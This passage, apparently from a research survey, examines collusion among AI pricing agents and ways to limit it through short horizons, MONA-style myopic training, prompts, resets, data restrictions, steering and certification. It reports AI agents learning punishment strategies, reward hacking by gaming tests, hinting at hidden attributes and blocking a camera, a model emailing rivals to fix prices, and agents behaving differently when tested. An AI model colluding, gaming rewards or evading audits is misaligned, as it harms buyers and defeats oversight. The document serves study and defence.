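Whether this punishment works also depends on patience. In the simplest case, the two copies take turns undercutting each other, so the deviator has the lower price in one round and the higher price in the next. It gains 0.395 times one round's competitive profit, then loses 0.434 times that profit. The cut is unprofitable only if the discount factor δ is above 0.395/0.434, or about 0.91. An agent with δ = 0.9, the value the models trained with, would still gain from it.

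### The price war the models did not find

Always answering the cheating rival's price cuts with a price war would have earned about 5% more over an episode than matching them. A war cost 27% of a round's competitive profit but prevented cheating for ten rounds. Without help, none of the language models learned that wars earned more. Across roughly 40,000 responses to the rival's cuts, each of the nine main training runs included only 5 to 23 wars, too few for the models to learn from.

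When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with a price war and gave the model credit for it, all four Qwen3-0.6B runs with δ = 0.9 learned to start price wars themselves. With δ = 0, the same forced wars had no effect, and the model settled at the competitive price. Q-learners, which try every price at random, showed the same contrast. With δ = 0.9, 49 out of 50 used the price war in at least a tenth of their answers, while none used it with δ = 0.

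A model therefore needed foresight to be able to learn to punish, but whether it did so depended on exploration. Today's small models fail to find price wars, but it is risky to treat this as a safeguard because a developer who trains with more varied experience could remove it by accident. Training with δ = 0, by contrast, removed the reason to learn price wars.

Training without foresight (δ = 0) did not lower every collusive-looking outcome. In the financial market, Qwen3-0.6B learned to place orders equal to the asset's value, whatever its rival did. At one level of market activity, this rule happened to earn as much as a cartel would. The model learned the same rule with δ = 0 and followed it even when it had no rival.

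### An end date the models did not use

Training episodes always ended after round 16, and the prompt showed the current round number, so an agent could learn to cut its price in the last round, when its rival could no longer retaliate. Friedrich and colleagues' DQN airlines similarly learned to cut their prices shortly before departure. But Tran and Yu found that none of their language models had learned to cut prices at the end. In the tests, pairs that held a high price kept it past round 16 and up to round 100.

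The round number affected when some models punished. One model that had learned the price war started one after a 20% price cut in round 3, but in round 51 it merely followed a similar cut. Its training included no rounds beyond 16. An auditor would have missed the price war by testing this model only late in a long run, and would have overestimated how long the threat would last by testing it only at the start.

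## Ways to impose a short horizon or a restricted view

A developer can shorten an agent's horizon during training, and the firm that deploys the agent can try to shorten it in the prompt. Other parties control what the agent remembers, which agents it interacts with and what it sees of its rivals. Each control depends on a different party and leaves different evidence for an auditor.

| Control | Who can apply it | What an auditor could check |
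|---|---|---|
| Low δ, or a separate reward for each step | Whoever trains the agent | Training code and logs |
| Short-term goal in the prompt | The firm that deploys the agent | The full prompt and every later change to it |
| Truncated context or regular resets | The firm or its software supplier | A log of everything the agent reads before it acts |
| Changing partners | A marketplace, an auctioneer, or a designer who assigns AI agents to tasks | Records of who met whom |
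| Delayed, aggregated or withheld data on rivals | Data suppliers, marketplaces and regulators | Data feeds and other inputs to the software |

### Drexler's conditions

Safety researchers proposed some of these controls for reasons unrelated to prices. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, considered how people could get trustworthy answers from untrusted AI systems far more capable than themselves. One plan is to have several systems check each other's answers, which fails if the systems collude to deceive people. Drexler therefore listed conditions that make such collusion easier or harder, and later adapted the argument in an essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

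| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors |
| Collusion survives some defections | A single defector ruins it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels |
| Repeated decisions, visible actions | One-off decisions, limited observation |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge |

The fifth row combines a short horizon with a restricted view. Drexler thinks designers can often get both easily, because it is natural to apply a fixed model to a series of separate problems, and the model then makes each decision without regard to earlier ones. He considers the other conditions practical too, for instance because competing systems produce better answers and any one of several different critics may expose a deceptive answer.

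One objection is that very capable systems might cooperate without a shared history, by predicting each other's reasoning. The repeated-game argument does not cover this possibility, so Drexler's case depends heavily on having many systems that differ from one another.

Pricing agents meet fewer of his conditions. A shop can't choose how many rivals it has, it must show customers its prices, and it will be selling again tomorrow. A fixed model can also repeat previously learned behavior in each new decision. One of the small models that Tran and Yu trained kept its price at about $2.00 against a copy of itself, although neither copy punished price cuts.

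### Rewarding one step at a time

Research on *myopic training* began with a different worry, that an AI system might behave well in training only so that it could pursue other goals afterwards. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) points out that this deception makes sense only for a system whose goals extend beyond the next update to its parameters. A system that cares only about its current task gains nothing by waiting, just as a pricing agent with δ = 0 gains nothing by giving up profit now for profit later.

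Many useful actions bring benefits only later, so an agent with a short horizon may not take them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to reward such actions without giving the agent a long horizon. The method is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It was not designed to prevent collusion, and none of the paper's experiments involves competing sellers.

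In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning a reward for each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the tests with the reward that the program earns later. The model therefore learns to write tests that are correct but very easy to pass. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits each step only with

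$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can understand how each step helps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for its current step, but not any later reward. MONA does not prevent the agent from trying to mislead the overseer about the current step.

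The protection disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject the application from the summary alone. When the researchers based the approval on the decisions a frozen model made after reading the summary, the model in training learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, because this improved the frozen model's decisions.

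For a pricing agent, the choice of overseer would be critical. Suppose one of the cable shops uses MONA, and the overseer is a manager with δ = 0.95 who expects any price cut to start a permanent price war. A cut earns the agent an extra $35 today. The manager values the lost future profits at 0.95 × 50/0.05 = $950 and reduces the approval by that amount, so the agent learns to keep its price high without any foresight. MONA discourages plans that the overseer does not understand, but a manager understands why a shop might avoid a price war. To prevent collusion, the overseer would have to ignore retaliation when setting the approval.

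Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that counts rewards only over a fixed number of further steps. This gives a sharper cutoff than δ, but even a short window can allow collusion. If a cable shop counts only today and tomorrow, and weights them equally, keeping the price high is worth 150 + 150 = $300 and cutting it is worth 185 + 100 = $285. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 32, defecting gains 18 points and costs 7 in each later round, so the threat of punishment deters defection only if the agent counts at least three later rounds. A designer who wants a window longer than the current round therefore needs to know the payoffs.

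Myopic training does not guarantee a myopic agent. Language models learn to predict one word or word fragment at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model may pursue long-term plans that its reinforcement learning never rewarded, and cite Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) on this risk. An auditor who finds δ = 0 in the training code should still test whether the agent punishes price cuts.

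### Short-term goals in the prompt

A short-term instruction is very easy to add, but just as easy to remove. Models respond to it very differently from one another, as the experiments in the previous section showed, and other wording in the prompt can affect their behavior as much as the horizon does.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with two prompts from Fish and colleagues' study. Both told the sellers to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. One also told them not to undermine profitability, and their average price was $1.73. The other suggested risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and the average price was $1.40, below the benchmark of $1.47. Each figure comes from only seven runs, but the difference is large. An auditor who checked only whether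 a prompt mentioned the long run would have treated the two prompts as equivalent.

Harmless-sounding language may also encourage coordination. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had two Gemini agents choose how much of two products to make. Agents prompted to outperform their rival took five rounds to specialise partially, while agents prompted to be efficient divided the products between them after two. Each version ran for only ten rounds, so this is weak evidence about wording. Jain and Kiran recommend that firms disclose their prompts and simulate the effects of different wordings before deployment. Simulation seems more useful than disclosure, since it is hard to predict from a prompt alone what a model will charge.

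### What survives a reset

A language model has no memory of earlier calls except what its software puts in the prompt. In Garra's experiment, the software supplied up to 100 rounds of market history and the agent's notes from the previous round. An operator can remove this memory by leaving both out, and anyone with a log of the prompts could check whether the operator had done so.

An agent's notes can influence the prices it sets. Garra describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues rewound finished markets and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged significantly more than it had the first time. A reset that clears the conversation but keeps the notes file would therefore preserve some of what sustains high prices.

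Removing only the notes is not enough to prevent collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), Riemer and colleagues gave two sellers market data but no notes. The sellers used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, and their market data began with prices within five cents of the benchmark. Their profit gain still averaged 0.44 over 300 rounds.

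Past prices also remain visible in the market. An agent that starts each morning with an empty memory can still look up its own shop's current price and its rival's. If its shop charges $1.80 and the rival charges $1.60, it can infer that the rival has undercut it and respond. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners colluded with no more information than this. Sales records and archived web pages can also reveal what happened earlier.

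### A patient owner with a short-sighted agent

Even an agent that truly maximises today's profit can serve an owner's long-term plan. Consider again the two shops with differentiated products and no costs, where the competitive benchmark is $100 and the monopoly price is $150. Each agent calculates the best price for today from the unit cost that its owner reports. If both owners report a cost of c, the agents settle at

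$$p = \frac{150 + c}{1.5}$$

If both owners report the true unit cost of zero, the price is $100. If both report a unit cost of $75, the price is $150. Neither agent looks beyond today, but the owners then earn monopoly profits and can punish each other by reporting lower costs.

The owners, rather than the agents, now play the repeated game. Suppose the owners revise their cost figures once a month and the agents adjust almost immediately. If the owners play grim trigger, permanently returning after any deviation to the figures that are best for a single month, they can sustain the $150 price with a monthly δ of at least about 0.52. A firm that discounts at 10% a year has a monthly δ of 0.99, well above that minimum.

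Both agents would pass any test for myopia. To detect the scheme, an auditor would have to compare the costs in the software with the firm's accounts. Price floors and sales targets can have a similar effect, so the auditor would need to check those too.

### Changing partners

Only someone who decides which agents meet can rotate them. An operator with many AI reviewers can send each piece of work to a different one, and a buyer can vary which suppliers it invites to bid. Rotation isn't possible for two petrol stations on the same road, because nobody decides which competitors they face.

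Rotation also does little to disrupt coordination if every new partner is a copy of the same model. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners lost most of their coordination when they changed partners because each pair had developed its own habits. Copies of one language model begin with the same habits, and some of the models that Tran and Yu trained could sustain high prices with a copy they had never interacted with. Records of which agents were paired should therefore include each agent's model and prompt, because a marketplace that rotates sellers without checking their software may pair copies of the same model.

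### Restricting data about rivals

A data supplier can withhold rivals' prices, release them late or publish only averages. Averaging hides little in a small market. With two sellers, each can work out the other's exact price from the average and its own. With ten, a 10% cut by one seller moves the average by only about 1%, which ordinary price changes might conceal.

US antitrust guidelines for health care used to combine delay with averaging. They generally treated a price survey as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and every statistic covered at least five providers, none of which contributed more than 25%. The Justice Department withdrew them in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. A Justice Department official said that machine learning and pricing algorithms had weakened the assumption that three-month-old data have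 little competitive value.

The Justice Department's case against RealPage concerned similar information. According to Jain and Kiran's summary, the department alleged that landlords used the company's software to share sensitive rent data and align their prices. The settlement that the department announced in November 2025 bars the software from using competitors' nonpublic data to set rents, and allows developers to train its models on such data only when the data are at least 12 months old. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* cites the version in the 2026 Federal Register, which was a proposed judgment and needed a court's approval to become final.

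A 12-month delay would not by itself stop patient firms from colluding. By the earlier formula for sellers of identical goods, up to 11 firms that discount at 10% a year could collude even if they took a year to discover a price cut. The ban on using current data to set rents matters more, because it removes the software's access to private data on what competitors are charging now. The ban does not cover rents that landlords advertise publicly.

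California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. Firms may not use such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law also makes it easier to bring a case without direct evidence of a conspiracy, which Riemer and colleagues see as a first step towards dealing with AI agents. New York passed a law in October 2025 that bars landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners.

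*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that rental records show both what competitors charge and what tenants are willing to pay. It cites work by Bimpikis and colleagues showing that restricting firms' data about consumers can harm consumers when firms compete. A regulator who withholds rental records to prevent collusion may therefore affect tenants in other, less predictable ways.

### Telling agents not to collude

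In three studies, researchers instead told agents directly not to collude, or gave them a similar warning, in markets with a benchmark price of about $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.93.

| Study | Model | Price without the instruction | Price with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues | Small DeepSeek model | $1.67 | $1.90 |
| Riemer and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | $1.55 | $1.47 |
| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | GPT-5-mini, two patient agents | $2.31 | $1.04 |
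| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1, with the prompt about protecting profitability | $1.73 | $1.58 |

Only GPT-5.4 ended at the benchmark. The instruction made the small DeepSeek model charge more, but its profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.19, so both buyers and sellers were worse off. When the researchers added Wikipedia's description of a cartel, the price rose to $2.07, above the monopoly level. They think the extra text made the small model less rational, and GPT-5.4's response to the same prompts supports this.

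GPT-5-mini had the opposite problem. Its price of $1.04 was barely above its cost of $1, much as it had been when the prompt made both agents myopic. Both instructions may have made this model compete as hard as possible without changing how it weighed the future.

The table shows that an instruction that works well on one model can make another worse. It cannot show which kind of model follows instructions most reliably, because the studies differ in their prompts and in what the agents could remember. Garra's agents, for example, received a warning that someone was monitoring the market, which is not quite the same as an instruction to avoid collusion.

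Garra also tried changing what the agents earned. In one version, a simulated regulator deducted a penalty that grew as a seller's past overcharges accumulated. The agents saw only their reduced profits, not the formula, but the average price fell from $1.73 to $1.51. The formula uses the true competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate. In another version, a third seller charged random prices around the old benchmark, and the two agents' average price fell to $1.33, below the new benchmark of $1.38. The extra competitor therefore removed the markup without shortening the agents' horizons.

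A regulator without such a formula may find it harder to design penalties. When Riemer and colleagues had another copy of the small DeepSeek model decide the fines, the price fell only from $1.67 to $1.64.

### Steering the model from inside

Riemer and colleagues had more success when they changed the small model's internal activity. They began with ten simulated markets and ran ten short continuations from each round to estimate how that round affected later profits. They then selected the 50 rounds that moved markets most towards collusion and the 50 that moved them most towards competition.

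For each group, the researchers averaged the activations the model produced while reasoning. The difference between the two averages is a *steering vector*, a direction in those activations associated with collusive behaviour. The researchers could then add or subtract this vector while the model wrote its reasoning and chose a price.

| Steering | Average price | Profit gain (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards competition | $1.49 | 0.01 |
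| None | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Strongly towards collusion | $1.77 | 0.78 |

The method also worked at other price scales, and the same examples produced effective vectors for most of the Qwen3 models tested. Steering one of two agents affected profits, but steering one of three had no statistically significant effect.

These results do not show why prices fell. Steering may have weakened the threat of punishment, or it may just have made the model more likely to choose lower numbers. The reason may not matter to buyers, but a designer who needs to know whether the agents still punish price cuts would have to test that separately.

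Steering requires access to the model's internal activity while it runs, and anyone with that access can reverse the steering. The change would not be apparent from the written reasoning. Riemer and colleagues asked seven language models to judge whether the agents' reasoning looked collusive, and none of the models' judgments tracked the shift from competitive to collusive pricing.

### Who would enforce the limits

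A firm that profits from high prices has little reason to adopt any of these controls. If two patient agents are both charging $1.80, the demand formula behind the earlier DeepSeek experiment suggests that a firm that made only its own agent myopic would lose about 9% of its profit, using prices from the representative run with one myopic agent. The firm would lose about 19% if only its rival did so, and each firm would lose about 32% if both did. Firms therefore have reason to resist a market-wide rule as well as to avoid acting alone. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* raises the same problem for anti-collusion prompts and adds that regulators may be unable to verify that firms use them.

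Riemer and colleagues propose that reasoning agents should have to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions in real markets. The tests would be secret and change often, and each agent would face copies of itself as well as rivals known to be competitive or collusive. Passing would require prices near the competitive benchmark as well as no extra profit. Checking profit alone could miss high prices, since the small DeepSeek model given the cartel description charged $2.07 but had a profit gain of only 0.01.

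An agent might recognise that it is being tested and compete only during the test. Riemer and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which polluted less in emissions tests than on the road. They suggest checking the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, since its written reasoning may not reveal this.

They would tie each certificate to a fixed prompt template too, so that new instructions, further training or steering would void it. For a myopic pricing agent, the certificate would also have to cover the figures that fill the template. Otherwise the two owners who report a false cost of $75 could use certified agents, change nothing else in the prompt, and still charge the monopoly price.

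## What the limits cost in capability

A limit that prevents collusion can also make an agent worse at its job. Suppose an agent has one item to sell. It can take $60 today, or wait until tomorrow for an 80% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of nothing. Waiting brings in $80 on average, but a day later, so the agent waits only if 80δ > 60, or δ > 0.75. Collusion in the prisoner's dilemma with R = 40 needs a δ of only 0.40. Any δ low enough to prevent that collusion also makes the agent take the $60, which costs a patient owner about $20 per item.

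If today's offer were $24 instead, the agent would wait at any δ above 0.30. A designer could then set δ at 0.35. The agent would value waiting at $28 and turn down the $24, but it would be too impatient to collude.

### When a safe range exists

Write δ_work for the patience an agent needs to do its own work well, and δ* for the critical discount factor of the collusion that the designer wants to prevent. A safe range exists when

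$$\delta_{\text{work}} < \delta^*$$

An agent with several jobs needs a discount factor high enough for the job that requires the most patience. If it also meets rivals in several markets, δ* is the lowest critical discount factor among those markets, calculated to allow for punishments harsher than grim trigger.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every decision problem with finitely many situations and actions has a *Blackwell discount factor*, a level of δ above which more patience no longer changes the best policy. If that level is below δ*, a designer can choose a δ between the two without losing any capability. This test is stricter than necessary if the owner would accept small losses. But below the Blackwell level, more foresight can make an agent perform worse. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one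 step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. A designer therefore has to test the exact setting the agent will use.

If no safe range exists, the designer may be able to create one by making collusion harder. The table shows how this works for the $60 sale, which requires a δ above 0.75.

| Conditions in the R = 40 game | Critical δ for collusion | Range that keeps the better sale |
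|---|---|---|
| Agents choose every round and see everything | 0.40 | None |
| Agents must keep each choice for four rounds | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Agents notice one deviation in 20 | 0.93 | 0.75 to 0.93 |

The second row follows from δ⁴ ≥ 0.40, and the third from the formula for imperfect detection. Combining a moderate limit on patience with restricted observation can therefore prevent collusion at a δ where neither would alone.

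But the $60 sale requires waiting only one round. If the better offer took ten rounds to arrive, the agent would need a δ above 0.97, which would rule out all of these ranges. Software that reprices every hour does much of its useful work over days or weeks, so a single δ often can't prevent collusion and still allow that work.

Real learners may leave a designer more room than the theory does, as Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners did at R = 40, but the designer can't count on better learners to do the same.

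### Why less foresight sometimes helps

An agent usually has to estimate how the world responds to its actions, and the errors in those estimates add up as it plans further ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the δ that an agent plans with from the δ_true that its owner cares about. Suppose the agent knows its rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, but has only n observations of what follows each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − q, the value it loses by planning with δ is at most

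$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\delta_{\text{true}}}-\frac{1}{1-\delta}\right)+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\delta)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\delta|}{q}}$$

The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, and equals the difference between the two effective horizons multiplied by the largest reward. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with δ and shrinks as the agent collects more data. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_δ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at that δ under some assignment of consequences to actions.

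A short horizon protects against error because it limits how many policies can be optimal. At a discount factor of δ = 0, only the policy of taking the largest immediate reward can be optimal (if there are no ties), so bad data cannot mislead the agent into choosing another. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal once δ is close enough to 1, so a patient agent has many more ways to overfit its plan to noise in the data.

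Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size with δ_true = 0.99. They gave the agents between 5 and 50 short sequences of experience. The best δ for planning averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. A firm new to a market might therefore lose little, or even gain, from a limit near the collusion threshold. As its data improved, the same limit would hurt its performance more, and the firm would have more reason to remove it.

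The formula guarantees little when δ is very low. With δ_true = 0.99 and δ = 0.40, the first term allows a loss of 98 times the largest reward, when the most any policy can earn is 100 times that reward. This is a worst case, and the loss will be much smaller on many tasks, but only a test can show which ones.

Poor observation also makes foresight less valuable. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and then merged states so that the agent could tell fewer of them apart. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as they merged more states. When the agent could not tell any states apart, a myopic policy was as good as any other.

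They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with δ between 0 and 0.98. With accurate sensors, the most patient agents did best. With slightly noisy sensors, less patient agents could do better, and with very noisy sensors no δ worked. A restricted view can therefore lower δ_work as well as raise δ*. However, δ_work may fall partly because an agent that sees less has fewer good plans to lose by being less patient, which is itself a loss of capability.

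### Where short horizons fail

These limits can cause failures much worse than a slightly lower score. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent that can either reach a goal in five steps, which cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or go back and forth forever at a cost of 1 per step. Reaching the goal costs 15 in total, while the cost of wandering grows without limit, but an agent that discounts future costs with a δ below about 0.92 chooses to wander. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a fixed cutoff has no better guarantee, because the agent ignores any reward just past the last step it counts, however large.

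Discounting also discourages information gathering, because the benefits come later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent designed to value information with one that planned only for reward. On two tasks that required several observations before a decision, the first agent's success rate was 7 and 22 percentage points higher at δ = 0.99, but the two agents behaved identically at δ = 0.9. On a third task, which could be solved with one kind of observation, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every δ tested.

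Even δ = 0.99 may be too low for long jobs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained a network to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. The network matched a reference policy on problems of size 50 but fell 8% short at size 100. The paper attributes this to the longer runs exceeding the effective horizon of 100 steps.

More lookahead isn't always better, however. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps a planner simulated before each action in four control tasks. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9–86% lower than at the planner's usual depth of six, and planning took at least three times as long.

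For language models, the effect of discounting depends on whether a step is a whole pricing decision or part of the reasoning behind it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to encourage shorter reasoning. Above some value of δ, the best policy is the shortest one that still gives the right answer as often as possible. Below that value, guessing can be the better policy. Suppose a guess takes two steps and is right 80% of the time, while careful reasoning is always right but takes three steps, or four in one case out of ten. Careful reasoning is then better only if δ is above about 0.82. A designer can avoid this loss of accuracy by discounting between pricing decisions but not within the reasoning for each one.

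### What MONA gave up

MONA, which rewards each step separately and adds an overseer's approval, offers some of the best evidence on what short-sighted training costs. Farquhar and colleagues gave it and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards on three tasks:

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Higher measured reward, worse on independent tests | Lower measured reward, better on independent tests |
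| Summarise and decide loan applications without using nationality | Score above 0.4, by hinting at nationality | Score of about 0.4, the most possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in a small grid, watched by a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the programming task, the model given ordinary training ended up writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, its tests used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training, so the result does not show how MONA would affect a model working at its best.

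In the loan task, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA lost only the extra score available from using nationality, which the designers did not want.

The box task shows more clearly how a short horizon by itself limits capability. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, and with inaccurate approval it needed a longer one to do well. When the researchers made cheating harder by requiring the agent to place more boxes in front of the camera, they could lengthen the horizon further before cheating appeared. As with pricing, a safe range of horizons exists when good behaviour takes less foresight than bad.

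Approval can also remove the need to find a single δ that suits both. In the $60 sale, an overseer who adds $80 of approval for waiting gets a fully myopic agent to wait, and the same overseer can withhold approval for avoiding a price war. In theory, approval that perfectly reflects the value of the best policy lets MONA match that policy, and approval based on an expert's policy lets it do at least as well as the expert.

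MONA can't reward a good plan that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. Farquhar and colleagues expect ordinary training to earn more measured reward than MONA, almost by definition. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because those systems pose limited risks.

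### Running a business

In Vending-Bench, a benchmark from Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for months and tries to make as much money as it can. It has to pay for stock before selling it. If a can costs $1 today and sells for $2 three days later, buying it makes sense only when 2δ³ is at least 1, which requires a daily discount factor δ of at least about 0.79. An agent that counted only today's profit would sell what it had and never reorder.

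The same kind of business also lets models collude. In 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, competing with other models in a version with several machines, had emailed its rivals and arranged common prices. The emails make this an explicit agreement, which is easier to detect than tacit collusion. Collusion also makes it harder to use money earned as a measure of skill. If a horizon limit lowered earnings, the model might have become worse at managing stock, or it might just have stopped fixing prices.

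Airlines also need to plan, because a seat sold cheaply today can't be sold later to a passenger who would pay more. Friedrich and colleagues' simulated airlines also learned to collude.

Finding the best price can require giving up some profit now to earn more later, which an agent that ignores the future has no reason to do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested a DeepSeek model as the only seller in a market whose demand it did not know. The model started at $1.33–$1.50, tried prices as high as $5.00, and settled at about $1.82 after 224 rounds. By the market's demand formula, it then earned at least 25% more per round than at its starting prices.

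The two myopic GPT-5-mini agents set prices of about $1.05, so low that each earned some 90% less than at the competitive benchmark. The two myopic DeepSeek agents lost no profit by this measure, so a short horizon does not necessarily cause such a loss.

The demand formula implies that buyers gained about 4% more than the sellers lost, because the price was closer to cost. Whether the lost profit counts as a drawback depends on whose interests the designer has in mind. But a shop with rent to pay might not survive on a tenth of its usual profit, and buyers would then have one fewer seller to choose from.

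### Cooperation worth keeping

The formula for δ* has no term for customers or anyone else outside the game. The patience that sustains a high price also sustains cooperation that people want, so limiting δ reduces both.

Suppose two agents can check each other's work each round. Checking costs an agent c and is worth b to its partner. If both threaten to stop helping after a refusal, an agent that refuses saves c today and loses b − c in every later round. They can keep helping each other when

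$$\delta \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

If checking saves the partner five hours, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.20 when the check takes one hour and at least 0.60 when it takes three. A limit of 0.35 therefore leaves the first case unaffected but prevents cooperation in the second. In general, a limit on patience preserves favours that take little effort relative to their value and removes the others, even though they are also worth doing.

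Honest dealing with customers also depends on how much an agent values future profit. Suppose one of the cable shops can save $20 today by sending out faulty cables, but will lose $10 of profit every day afterwards as customers leave. Its agent will send good cables only if its δ is at least 0.67. A δ of 0.35 would end collusion between the shops, but it would also give their customers worse cables.

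An owner can restore some of the lost capability by rewarding or penalising an agent sooner. The owner can reward the agent as soon as it makes a useful check, or penalise it on the day it sells a faulty cable. Someone must then recognise good work immediately, as the overseer must in MONA.

### Competing against an unrestricted rival

A myopic agent, which always chooses the best action for today, is predictable, and a patient rival can exploit this. Suppose two sellers with no costs choose how many units to sell, and the price is $120 minus the total number of units. If each seller chooses its best response to the other, each sells 40 units at $40 and earns $1,600. If a patient rival instead keeps selling 60 units, the myopic agent's best response is to sell 30. The price falls to $30, the rival earns $1,800 and the myopic agent earns $900.

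A patient agent could resist by continuing to sell 40 units. This would reduce its profit from $900 to $800 but cut the rival's to $1,200, less than the rival earns in ordinary competition. The myopic agent will never give up that $100. Its weakness does benefit buyers in this market, because the price is lower.

When sellers choose prices, a short horizon may be an advantage. In the DeepSeek pair with one patient and one myopic agent, the myopic one undercut its rival and earned more. A restricted view was more costly. The DeepSeek seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 while the rival charged $1.55. At those prices, the rival's profit is about 12% higher under the demand formula. The restricted seller's best price that day was about $1.51, so its mistake cost it roughly 3%. It still earned more than it would have at the benchmark, since both sellers priced above that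 level.

Hidden prices also make it harder to learn what customers want. When sales drop, a seller cannot tell whether its own price was too high or its rival cut prices. Suppose a shop varies its price by $5 either way to measure how many customers it loses for each dollar it adds. If unseen changes in the rival's price cause as much variation in the shop's sales as everything else combined, the shop needs twice as many days to reach the same accuracy, such as 800 instead of 400. During that time the shop may charge too much or too little, and its customers bear part of the cost.

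### An experiment to measure both

No published study seems to measure collusion and capability in the same agents while varying their horizon. The closest is an auction experiment that Farquhar and colleagues report in an appendix. Two language model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with its own maximum value for the item. Each agent had the higher maximum in half of the auctions, so they could have taken turns winning for a penny. The researchers expected ordinary training to lead to this arrangement and MONA to prevent it.

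During ordinary training, the agents tried to coordinate. Some told each other their limits. Others signalled them in the opening bid, with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. Rewards jumped when this worked, but the agents always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues blame the lack of lasting collusion on the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. Because collusion did not last under ordinary training, the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

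A better experiment would start from a market where collusion reliably appears, such as Calvano and colleagues' market, using either Q-learners or the small language models that Tran and Yu trained against a cheating rival. Researchers would train agents at six or more values of δ between 0 and 0.95 and give every agent two tests.

In the first test, the agent would run a shop with no competitors and would have to buy stock one round before selling it. Stock that sells for $100 is worth buying at $30 only if δ is at least 0.30, and at $75 only if δ is at least 0.75. By varying the cost, the researchers could predict where each agent should start to fail. They could also report each agent's earnings as a share of the highest possible profit. Collusion could not inflate this score because the shop has no rivals.

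The second test would put the same agent in a market with another learner. The researchers would compare prices with the competitive benchmark, force price cuts to see whether they are punished, and calculate the most profitable way to deviate. Plotting the results of the two tests against each other would show whether any δ preserves, say, 95% of the shop's possible profit while removing the threat of punishment. Repeating the experiment with hidden rival prices, and again with an overseer's approval for buying stock, would show whether either change widens the range of δ that does both.

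The researchers would also have to train the agents enough at every δ, because an agent that had learned badly could be mistaken for one too short-sighted to plan or collude.
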